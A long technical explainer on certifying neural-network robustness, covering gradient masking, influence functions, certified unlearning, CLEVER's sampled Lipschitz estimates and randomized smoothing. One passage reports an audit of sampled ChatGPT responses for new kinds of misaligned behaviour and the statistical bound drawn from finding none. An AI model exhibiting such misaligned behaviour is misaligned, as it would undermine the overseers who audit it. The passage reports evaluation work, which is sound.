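Even for smooth networks, M is unknown after ordinary training. Researchers compute an upper bound on it layer by layer, which tends to be loose. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, warn that a bound far above the true curvature makes the certificate vacuous. The method can work well, but mainly on networks trained for it. Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer network normally, and it reached 61.89 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0 percent certified accuracy at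 radius 36/255. With a penalty on the curvature bound during training, the same design reached 62.1 percent accuracy and 52.09 percent certified accuracy.

M also has to be a bound rather than an estimate. Singla and Feizi distinguish their work from earlier training methods that penalised an estimate of curvature at the training inputs. Those methods improved robustness against attacks but did not produce certificates.

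### Defences that hid their gradients

The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, also treats the model as linear. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the worst change to a linear function's input moves every pixel by the full permitted amount, up or down according to the sign of the function's slope for that pixel. The attack makes this change in a single step. If the model's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) were linear across the ball, accuracy under this attack would equal the true robust accuracy.

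*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared one-step attacks with stronger ones on CIFAR-10 classifiers. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. Every attack in the table could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Classifier | No attack | One step | Many steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained against many-step attacks | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Trained against one-step attacks of size 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
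| Adversarial Interpolation (published defence) | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter (published defence) | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |

The second classifier was more accurate under the one-step attack than with no attack, yet the many-step attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for similar networks. The loss rose sharply near the image and then fell, so a full-sized step went past the peak. Nobody had designed this network to hide its gradients, but training rewarded it only for resisting one-step attacks, and it could do that by hiding its gradients.

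The two published defences also withstood the attack that takes many small steps, and only the wider set of attacks revealed their weakness. When Gomes removed the limit on pixel changes, the many-step attack still left Adversarial Interpolation with 4 percent accuracy. This was another warning sign, because a working attack could turn every image plain grey and should therefore reduce accuracy to zero.

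Athalye and colleagues exposed the same weakness in published defences in 2018, and it persists. Brau and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring pattern in which a defence resists known attacks but weakens under stronger or better-tuned ones.

### Predicting the effect of removing training data

Influence functions apply the tangent to training data instead of inputs. They estimate how a trained model would change if some of its training examples had been missing. Give each example a weight of 1, so that removing it means reducing its weight to 0. An influence function takes the derivative of the model's parameters at weight 1 and extends that line all the way to 0. The estimated change in the parameters is

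H⁻¹ × (sum of the removed examples' loss gradients),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A user can check the estimate by retraining without the examples, but retraining for every possible removal would be far too expensive.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi made this comparison for several image classifiers. For a chosen test image, they removed the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, one at a time, and briefly retrained the model from its existing parameters after each removal. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual effects for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. For LeNet, another small network, the correlation was 0.83 for the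 highest-loss image and 0.28 for an image with median loss.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, both measured correlations were below 0.15. This result is hard to interpret because the retrained models used for comparison were noisy. Two more rounds of training with no images removed changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined such experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

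The estimates can also fail when the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate local minima. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regression models, a simple type of classifier, on five datasets of images, text and sound. They removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training examples and refitted each model. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, so someone using them to check whether a result depends on a few examples could wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

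Ordinary linear regression shows where the underestimate comes from. Removing one data point changes the fitted coefficients by exactly the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the fit towards itself. If the leverage is 0.5, the true effect is twice the estimate.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) constructs a much more extreme case, with 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1 and a single point added at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope is almost 1 with the added point and almost −1 without it. The added point's leverage is about a billionth short of 1, so the influence function predicts a change of about two billionths instead of 2. A search for the most damaging point using influence scores picked a different point and predicted that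 the slope would stay positive. Refitting without that point seemed to confirm the prediction.

Computing the exact effect of removing each point fixes that case, but the method can still fail when several points are removed together. In another dataset, ten outliers among 1,010 points changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Removing any one of them changed the slope little because the other nine still affected the fit, so adding up the ten exact effects missed the change of sign. A greedy method found all ten by repeatedly removing the most influential point and refitting. It passed all of the realistic tests, but Huang and colleagues also show that it fails on specially constructed datasets.

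### Certified unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to delete the influence of particular training records without retraining from scratch. In certified unlearning, a proof limits how much the result can differ from a retrained model. The probability of any outcome under unlearning and its probability under retraining may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, most certified methods for convex losses use Newton updates, which are closely related to influence functions. A Newton update recomputes the Hessian without the deleted records and is exact when the loss is quadratic.

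For other losses, the proof needs a limit on how quickly the Hessian changes, which serves the same purpose as M does for the margin. This limit bounds the gradient left after the update. The proof also needs strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, to turn the bound on the gradient into a bound on the distance from the retrained model.

Earlier proofs assumed strong convexity everywhere. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) showed that, for a convex loss, strong convexity near the update is enough. The paper also worked out the size of the error for logistic regression with n examples and d normally distributed features, when both d and the number of removed examples, k, are much smaller than √n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Newton update's error grows as kd/n²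 on average for random removals, and as (k² + kd)/n² for the worst choice of removals. Accuracy on random removals is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on worst-case removals once k is much larger than d.

These methods typically hide the remaining error by adding random noise in proportion to the proven bound on that error. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that if the deleted records differ systematically from the rest, the retrained model is further from the original model. The bound then grows, so the certificate requires more noise.

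A proof can also apply to the finished model, regardless of how it was produced. If the loss on the remaining data is strongly convex, the length of its gradient is at least μ times the distance from the minimum, which is the retrained model. A model with a gradient of length 0.01 and μ = 0.1 must therefore be within 0.1 of the retrained model. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this check for regularised logistic regression. Deep networks don't have strongly convex losses, so a small gradient doesn't bound their distance from a retrained model.

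Audits support the distinction between certified and uncertified methods. An audit tests for detectable differences between unlearning and retraining and computes a lower bound on ε. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), certified methods had very small lower bounds, while the bounds for uncertified methods often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, such an ε offers no meaningful protection. But a small lower bound doesn't prove that ε is small, because a better audit might find a larger bound.

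### When a linear estimate is useful

Linear estimates take little compute, and in many tasks a later check can catch their errors. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work on a trial of small loans to more than 16,500 households, in which removing 15 households from the analysis reversed the conclusion. At one second per analysis, trying every set of 16 would take more than 10⁴⁶ years. An influence function can identify a candidate set almost immediately, and rerunning the analysis once without that set shows whether the result changes. If it does, the finding is conclusive even though the set was chosen using an estimate.

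Linear estimates can also guide training. CURE, a defence in Gomes's comparison, penalises estimated curvature. It kept 33.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while ordinary networks fell to zero. Its accuracy under the one-step attack was 40.5 percent, so the linear estimate was only seven points too high for this flatter model.

Influence functions are also accurate when the problem is close to linear. Rubinstein and Hopkins found in their experiments that influence estimates matched the results of retraining when there were far more examples than features, or when strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) kept the Hessian nearly constant. Ranking examples only requires getting their order roughly right, so a consistent underestimate may do no harm.

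Users can test whether a model is close enough to linear by comparing the tangent with the actual margin at nearby inputs, or a one-step attack with a many-step one. For influence functions, they can check the predictions by retraining after a few removals. A large discrepancy proves that the linear estimate is unreliable there, but close agreement confirms the estimate only for the cases they tried. In the worked network, the tangent matches the margin exactly on 99.9 percent of the interval from −1 to 1, so a comparison at 100 random points in that interval would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no error.

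## Lipschitz constants estimated from samples

A gradient at a single point doesn't show whether the function is steeper elsewhere in the ball. One improvement is to compute gradients at many random points and use the steepest. CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is based on this idea. Weng and colleagues designed the score for image classifiers too large for the exact verifiers of 2018. Its formula comes from a theorem that gives a true lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance, but the Lipschitz constant used in the formula is estimated from the sampled gradients.

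### The theorem

The theorem applies the Lipschitz certificate described earlier to a limited region. Take the margin over one rival class, and let L be its Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius R around x0. The certified radius is then

min(g(x0)/L, R),

and with several rivals it is the smallest of their radii. The cap at R is necessary because L says nothing about slopes outside the ball.

For a smooth network, L equals the maximum length of the margin's gradient in the ball. For the ℓ∞ norm, "length" again means the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. Weng and colleagues prove the same result for ReLU networks, using one-sided slopes at the kinks.

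This certificate is tighter than one based on a constant for the whole input space, because a steep region far from x0 no longer affects it. On the worked network with R = 0.5, the constant is 0.2. The ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, which the cap reduces to 0.5, so the theorem certifies nearly all of the true distance of 0.50045. With R = 1, the ball includes the dip, so the constant is 2000.2 and the certified radius drops to 0.0005. Both radii are valid lower bounds on the true distance.

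### Where the estimate enters

Computing L means maximising the gradient's length over a region with 784 coordinates for MNIST digits, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet. CLEVER uses sampling instead:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball, compute the gradient's length at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima and read off its upper endpoint, a.
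4. Report min(g(x0)/a, R) as the score.

The proof fails at step 4, where the estimate a replaces the Lipschitz constant L. The theorem would still hold if a were larger than L, but nothing guarantees that it is.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern must belong to one of three families. The reverse Weibull is the family with a finite upper limit, which suits a network whose gradients are bounded. The probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

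exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 for y at or above a,

where b sets the spread and c the shape.

Without the fit, the computed radius could be larger than the theorem's radius but never smaller, because the largest sampled gradient can't exceed L. The fit raises the estimate of L, because a reverse Weibull distribution has no values above its endpoint, so the fitted endpoint can't be below the largest value in the data. The fit may raise the estimate too little or too much, so the final radius can be too large or too small.

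Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a fitted curve with the data. Across their networks, the test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for 93 to 100 percent of images. This support is weaker than it sounds because they tested the curve on the same batch maxima they had fitted it to, which makes the standard test too lenient. More importantly, the test covers only the sampled gradients, and the samples may have missed the steepest part of the ball.

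ReLU networks also pose a theoretical difficulty. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer the gradient's length takes only finitely many values, since the network is linear on each of finitely many pieces. The maximum of a large enough batch will equal the greatest of these values, so the batch maxima won't follow a reverse Weibull distribution. With very many pieces, a smooth curve may still match the batch maxima closely, but the limit theorem doesn't justify extending that curve to L.

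### Sampling the worked network

On the interval from −1 to 1, the worked network is steep only between 0.5 and 0.502, which is 0.1 percent of the interval. The probability that 500 uniform samples all miss this part is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. If they do, every sampled slope has size 0.2 and so does every batch maximum, which leaves a fit with no variation to extrapolate from. The ratio is 5, and the cap reduces it to 1. A score of 1 means that the whole interval is reported as safe, but the true distance is about half that score.

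If even one sample lands in the steep part, the estimate rises to about 2000 and the score falls to 0.0005. The same procedure on the same network therefore returns either twice the true distance or a thousandth of it, depending on which points are sampled.

An underestimate of L can still give a valid radius. The score on this network is a valid lower bound whenever the estimate is at least 1/0.50045, or about 2, which is a thousandth of the true constant. Lipschitz certificates are often so loose that the radius stays valid despite a large error in the constant. That may be why CLEVER scores usually fall below the distances that attacks find. But the slack in the certificate varies from image to image, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the minimum adversarial distance.

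CLEVER's usual 512,000 samples would almost certainly include a point in the dip, because the network in the worked example has only one input. Small regions are much harder to hit in higher dimensions. With 10 coordinates, a region one tenth as wide as the ball's enclosing box in each coordinate fills 10^−10 of the box, and the probability that any of 500,000 uniform samples from the box would land in it is about 0.00005. With 784 coordinates, the region fills 10^−784 of the box.

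High-dimensional balls cause a further problem because nearly all of their volume lies close to the surface. Weng and colleagues used a radius of R = 5. For a CIFAR-10 image under Euclidean distance, the share of the ball's volume within 4.95 of the centre is 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10^−14. If the samples are uniform, the chance that any of the 512,000 falls there is about one in 50 million. Yet on one of their CIFAR-10 networks, an attack reached the runner-up class at an average distance of 0.262. Sampling would almost certainly have missed a steep region that close to the image.

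Weng and colleagues suggest increasing the number of batches and checking whether the score changes. A stable score is poor evidence here, because on the worked network, going from 50 samples to 100 leaves the score at 1 about nine times in ten.

### Scores that attacks contradicted

A score is false if an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance from the image smaller than the score. Weng and colleagues compared their scores with an attack by Carlini and Wagner on three ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images and Euclidean distance. For Inception-v3, the score was larger than the attack's distance for 25 percent of images when the target was the least likely class, 23 percent when it was a random class and 15 percent when it was the runner-up. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4 percent.

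They add that the gaps on Inception-v3 were fairly small. The small size matters if the score is meant as an estimate, but any gap in that direction makes a guarantee fail. The percentages are also minimums, because a score may be false even if the attack found no example close enough to show it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacks contradicted none of the ImageNet scores. Those scores were typically several times smaller than the attack distances, which left more room for error.

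The table shows some worse results on smaller networks, where the average score exceeded the average distance that the attack found on the same images. In each case, at least one individual score must have been false. The runner-up is the most likely class other than the correct one. A bounded ReLU, which its designers proposed as a defence, is a ReLU whose output stops rising at a ceiling.

| Network | Target class | Average attack distance | Average CLEVER score |
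|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

The bounded ReLU results also cast doubt on using CLEVER to compare networks. For the least likely class, the ordinary MNIST network had an average score of 1.257, so the defence appeared to make the network 2.6 times as robust. But the attack distances were almost the same, at 2.377 without the defence and 2.349 with it. Gradient masking may explain the discrepancy, because a bounded ReLU has zero gradient above its ceiling. The bounded ReLU network's score also changed the most when Weng and colleagues took more samples.

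An older sampling method did much worse. It estimates L from slopes between pairs of random points, and such a slope averages out any short, steep stretch between them. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the least likely target, this method gave an average score of 2.630, compared with 0.156 for CLEVER and an attack distance of 0.836. Weng and colleagues rejected the older method because its scores far exceeded the attack distances. That reason was sound, but it depended on attacks, and CLEVER was meant to measure robustness without relying on them.

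### The staircase and the reply

Goodfellow constructed a case in which CLEVER fails almost every time. The construction works on any network that small changes can fool, and it first rounds each input value to a multiple of 1/255. An 8-bit image already has about this precision, so the rounding makes little difference to the predictions. But the rounded network's output is flat except where the rounding jumps from one value to the next. A random point almost never lands on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero.

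A staircase is discontinuous and has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow ramp, which gives the rounded network a finite Lipschitz constant. Narrowing the ramps increases the true constant and can make the chance of sampling a ramp as small as desired. Samples can miss the dip in the worked network in the same way.

Goodfellow also argued that the theorem's conditions never hold exactly on a digital computer. Computers round numbers to a finite set of values, so a computed function is either constant or discontinuous. Sigmoid units, for example, can saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who sees a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the measurement failed.

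The staircase is a mathematical construction, and Goodfellow didn't test a trained model. The staircase disproves the general claim that CLEVER gives a lower bound, but it doesn't show how often the score fails in practice. The attack comparisons in the original CLEVER paper are better evidence on that question.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for people who can inspect the whole network. Such a person can apply a rounding layer when computing the scores but treat its output as equal to its input when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues had used this technique, backward pass differentiable approximation, to attack defences with masked gradients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that sampling at many points helps it avoid gradient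 masking near the original image.

They tested the technique on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 images and two transformations that mask gradients. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 after reducing each colour to 3 bits and 0.115 after JPEG compression. The average attack distance on the original network was 0.206. Hiding the gradients no longer raised the score, so the technique works against a masking layer that the evaluator can identify.

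It doesn't help with the worked network, because the dip comes from ordinary weights and ReLUs, so there is no separate layer to skip. The constant is also still estimated from samples.

Skipping the rounding layer creates another gap in the proof, because the sampled gradients are then those of the network without rounding. Suppose the margin is 0.1 − u, where u is the input rounded down to a multiple of 0.125. At an input of 0.1249, u is 0 and the margin is 0.1. Without rounding, the slope has size 1 everywhere, so the score is 0.1. But raising the input by 0.0001 raises u to 0.125 and lowers the margin to −0.025. The score is therefore a thousand times too large, even though 1 is the correct constant for the network whose gradients were sampled.

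The same paper introduces a second-order version of CLEVER. It uses the radius formula from the previous section, which requires a limit M on how fast the gradient changes, and estimates M by sampling. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, the two versions gave similar averages, such as 0.024 and 0.026 for the runner-up class. Weng and colleagues interpret this as agreement between the scores. But both versions rely on the same kind of sampling, so both could miss the same steep region.

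### Exact constants

LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes L exactly for ReLU networks under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method treats the input and the slope of each ReLU as unknowns and writes the network's structure as constraints between them. A standard solver for mixed-integer programs (optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) then finds the combination with the largest gradient. The method uses no sampling and its certificates are valid, but it handles only small networks. Computing L exactly is NP-hard in general.

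Fast-Lip, another method in their survey, gives an upper bound on L with less computation. It identifies which ReLUs are always on, always off or unstable within the ball, and assumes the unstable ones take whichever states make the gradient largest. Some of those combinations may be impossible, so the bound can be loose. The table compares the methods on the worked network.

| Method and interval | Constant | Radius | Status |
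|---|---:|---:|---|
| 500 samples, dip missed, −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 1 | False |
| 500 samples, dip found, −1 to 1 | About 2000 | 0.0005 | True, but not proved |
| Exact, −1 to 1 | 2000.2 | 0.0005 | Proved |
| Fast-Lip, −1 to 1 | 4000.2 | 0.00025 | Proved |
| Fast-Lip, −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Proved |

Fast-Lip's constant on the larger interval is twice the true one because Fast-Lip allows the first and third ReLUs to be on while the second is off, a combination no input can produce. On the smaller interval all three ReLUs are off, so the bound is exact. Sampling and Fast-Lip both produce 0.2, but Fast-Lip proves this bound for the interval it covers.

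Gradient ascent often finds steep gradients more efficiently than random sampling, but the largest gradient found is still only a lower bound on L. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a single layer's constant, also approaches its answer from below. Searching for steep gradients is useful for checking a proof, because any gradient larger than the claimed constant would refute it. Luo and colleagues used such a search as a sanity check on the constants they had derived for common activation functions.

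### How the estimate came to be described as a bound

The original CLEVER paper calls the score an estimate of a lower bound, but its conclusion lists "strong theoretical guarantees" among the score's advantages. The theorem guarantees a lower bound only when the true Lipschitz constant is used, and the score uses an estimate from samples, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The distinction is even less clear in the documentation of a software library that many developers could use without reading the original paper. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) write that CLEVER estimates a lower bound γ on the change needed to alter the classification, and that any change smaller than γ "implies" that the class stays the same. The same passage then says that the algorithm uses an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. But γ also denotes the score that the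 program returns, so a developer could easily conclude that no change smaller than that score can alter the class.

Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER more carefully in their 2026 survey. They class its results as tight empirical estimates and state that the method "does not yield a formal certificate".

### Guessed constants in control and safe exploration

Engineers face the same problem when they design controllers for machines whose behaviour they know only partly. They can often prove that a controller keeps the machine stable if the unknown part of its dynamics has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If the true constant is larger, the proof doesn't apply.

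In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) estimate L from records of the machine's past operation. They want a safe starting controller for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. They compute the slopes between pairs of data points, each of which, they note, underestimates L. They then smooth the slopes into a continuous distribution and take its upper edge as their estimate of L. Smoothing can move that edge beyond the largest observed slope, so this estimate can also be too high or too low.

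Chakrabarty and colleagues say that earlier estimation methods came with no certificate of quality. They claim stability only with high probability and under stated assumptions. One assumption is that the unknown function is as steep somewhere within the range of the data as it is anywhere else. Their example is 1.5 sin(q), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.5. The assumption holds if the data lie on both sides of q = 0, where the curve is steepest. If all the data lay between 1 and 2, the constant over that range would be only 0.81, and a controller designed for it would have no guarantee on the real machine.

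Covering the right range isn't enough. Suppose an engineer measured the margin of the network in the worked example at every tenth from −1 to 1. The dip lies inside that range, but all the measured points sit on the line 1 − 0.2x, so the slope between every pair has size exactly 0.2.

Safe exploration methods use such constants to decide which untried settings of a system are safe to test. Some use a Lipschitz constant, and others use an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, which is a measure of its complexity. In either case, the proof holds only if the number used is at least as large as the true value, and for an unknown system someone usually has to guess that number.

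Multiplying a measured slope by a large safety factor may still give too small a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the example network's margin represents a machine's distance from a hazard, and an engineer assumes a constant of 2, ten times the slope measured at x0. With that constant, the margin of 1 at x0 would imply that every setting less than 0.5 away is safe. A test at 0.49 then finds a margin of 0.902, which would extend the safe range up to 0.941. That range includes 0.501, where the margin is −1.1002.

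Simulation researchers use Lipschitz constants in a similar way, to rule out poor options without testing each one. If the value they use is too small, they may discard a good option. In *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, Keslin (2026) points out that data can't give an upper bound on the constant unless they cover every possible input. Data can give a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below the true constant with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α. Keslin proves that this number approaches the true constant as the amount of data grows.

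Keslin also suggests raising α so that the estimate exceeds the true constant more often, which would make it an upper bound "in some sense". But the guarantee only caps the probability of exceeding the constant at α and sets no minimum, so even a large α doesn't ensure that the estimate is high enough for a safety proof.

### Assumptions that would make sampling valid

Sampling can produce a real bound if something limits what happens between the samples. Take the smooth classifier from the previous section, which has the same margin and gradient at x0 as the worked network and a gradient that provably changes by at most M = 10 per unit of distance. Suppose someone measures its slope every 0.01 from −1 to 1 and finds none larger than 0.2. Every input is within 0.005 of a measurement, so

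L ≤ 0.2 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.25.

The ratio is 1/0.25 = 4, and the cap gives a certified radius of 1. With the same M, a single gradient gave a certified radius of only 0.427, so the 201 measurements more than doubled it. However, the samples must cover the whole region, and a grid this fine would need about 10^23 points in 10 input dimensions. The argument doesn't apply to ReLU networks because they have no finite M.

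A proof that steep regions can't be tiny would also help. If the gradient norm were known to be close to L in at least 0.1 percent of the ball, 6,905 independent samples would include a point from that region with a probability of 99.9 percent. Adding a proven limit on how far gradient norms there fall below L to the largest sampled norm would then give an upper bound on L at that confidence level. The 0.1 percent minimum is hard to prove because a sample that missed a small steep region would look the same as one from a ball without any.

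CLEVER could support a probabilistic guarantee if the batch maxima followed a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint L, and if it used an upper confidence limit for that endpoint instead of the best-fitting value, which may well be too low. Neither the goodness-of-fit test nor a stable score can establish that the maxima follow such a distribution, because both depend on gradients already sampled.

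## What random testing can and cannot guarantee

Random samples can't prove an upper limit on a function's slope, because the steepest part may lie between the sampled points. But they can prove an upper limit on how often something happens, because a region that thousands of samples have missed is unlikely to contain a large share of the inputs.

### Tests without failures

Suppose a model fails with unknown probability p on an input drawn from some distribution. If a tester draws n inputs independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. That chance is below 5 percent whenever p is larger than

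1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A tester who reports this number as an upper bound on p whenever all n tests pass will therefore report a false bound at most 5 percent of the time. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand passes give a bound of 0.3 percent, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million passes.

This is a real bound, provided that the draws are independent and come from the distribution named in the claim, and that the tester recognises every failure. It assumes nothing about the model's internal structure.

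In the worked example, an input drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 lands in the failing strip with probability 0.00055. A tester who draws 1,000 points has a 58 percent chance of missing the strip, and would then report that at most 0.3 percent of inputs fail. That report is true, but an attacker can make the network fail every time by submitting x = 0.501. More testing lowers the bound but never brings it to zero, and an attacker needs only one failing input.

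Ordinary users' prompts can also differ from the tested distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often five language models give harmful answers to harmful requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the most harmful of 25 plain, non-adversarial paraphrases, it was 19 percent.

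OpenAI has used a version of the zero-failure bound on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues audited about 700,000 sampled ChatGPT responses from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that no new kind occurred in more than 0.00286 percent of responses. A kind of misbehaviour that common would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5 percent. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which brings the total chance of error to 5 percent.

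The plain 3/n bound would have been 0.00043 percent, but it requires an audit that catches a behaviour even if it occurs only once in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would catch any behaviour occurring at least ten times. Their only evidence for this is that the audit found one fairly common behaviour in data from an earlier model. The sample excluded business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attachments.

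### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against an attacker who chooses the input, even though it relies on random samples. The network that labels the noisy copies is the base classifier, and the smoothed classifier returns its most probable label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image as follows:

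1. Make 100 copies of the image, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and take the most common prediction as the candidate class.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to that class.
3. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate class.
4. If p is above 1/2, report a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) in Euclidean distance. Otherwise abstain.

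Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2 for p = 0.977. The second step needs new copies because the class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck.

The radius comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose an attacker changes the image by a vector d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The base classifier may assign up to 1 − p of the original cloud to other classes, and nobody knows where those copies lie. The most damaging arrangement puts all of them at the far end of the cloud, in the direction of the attack. Even then, the candidate class keeps a share of

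Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ)

after the move, where Φ is the normal distribution function. This share stays above one half as long as ‖d‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible if p is all that is known about the base classifier.

Suppose that all 100,000 copies agree. At an error level of 0.001, the lower bound solves p^100,000 = 0.001, which gives p ≥ 0.99993. This is the same zero-failure bound as before, but with about 6.9/n instead of 3/n because the error level is stricter. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the unrounded bound gives 3.81, so the certified radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies disagree, the radius falls to about 2.29σ.

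The radius grows slowly with the number of copies, even in the best case. The table uses the same error level and rounds every figure down.

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.19σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.34σ |

Raising σ also increases the radius, but the base classifier must then classify noisier images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images as correctly classified at radius 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67 percent standard accuracy. At radius 3.0 they certified 12 percent, and standard accuracy was 44 percent. The base classifier was ResNet-50, and each certificate took 110 seconds.

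### Why samples can support a worst-case radius

Randomized smoothing uses samples only to estimate the probability that the classifier picks the candidate class when noise is added to one image. The defender chooses the noise and knows its distribution exactly, and an attacker can change the image but not the noise. The theorem covers every change to the image within the radius without further sampling.

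Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that connects smoothing to Lipschitz certificates. If p(x) is the true probability of the candidate class for noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. Φ⁻¹(p(x)) therefore serves as the margin, and dividing it by 1/σ gives the certified radius. Unlike in CLEVER, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is known in advance, and only the margin is estimated from samples, with a proper confidence bound.

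For the worked network, we apply the margin formula to all real numbers, since noise can carry a copy outside the interval from −1 to 1. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of x0 = 0 lands in the failing strip with probability 0.00024, so the exact radius is 0.87. If 24 of 100,000 copies landed in the strip, the procedure would report a certified radius of 0.83.

Both radii are larger than 0.50045, the base network's minimum adversarial distance. This is consistent because the base network and the vote predict different classes at x = 0.501. Only 0.18 percent of the noisy copies of 0.501 land in the strip, so the original class still wins the vote easily. Anyone who certifies the vote but deploys the base network has no guarantee at 0.501.

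The error level applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten certificates could be false on average. Dividing the error level by 10,000 would give 99.9 percent confidence that all the certificates are true, and for unanimous votes it would reduce the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.59σ.

A deployed system also has to estimate the vote from a limited number of copies, and it abstains when the result is too close. One of the ImageNet classifiers abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies per prediction and on 1 percent with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force the system to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

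### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a model's predictions so that a chosen share of the resulting ranges, such as 90 percent, will contain the true value. For example, a network might estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. An engineer runs it on 999 parts that were not in the training data and whose true lifetimes are known, then sorts the errors by size. If the 900th smallest error is 20 flight hours, the engineer reports every new estimate as plus or minus 20 hours.

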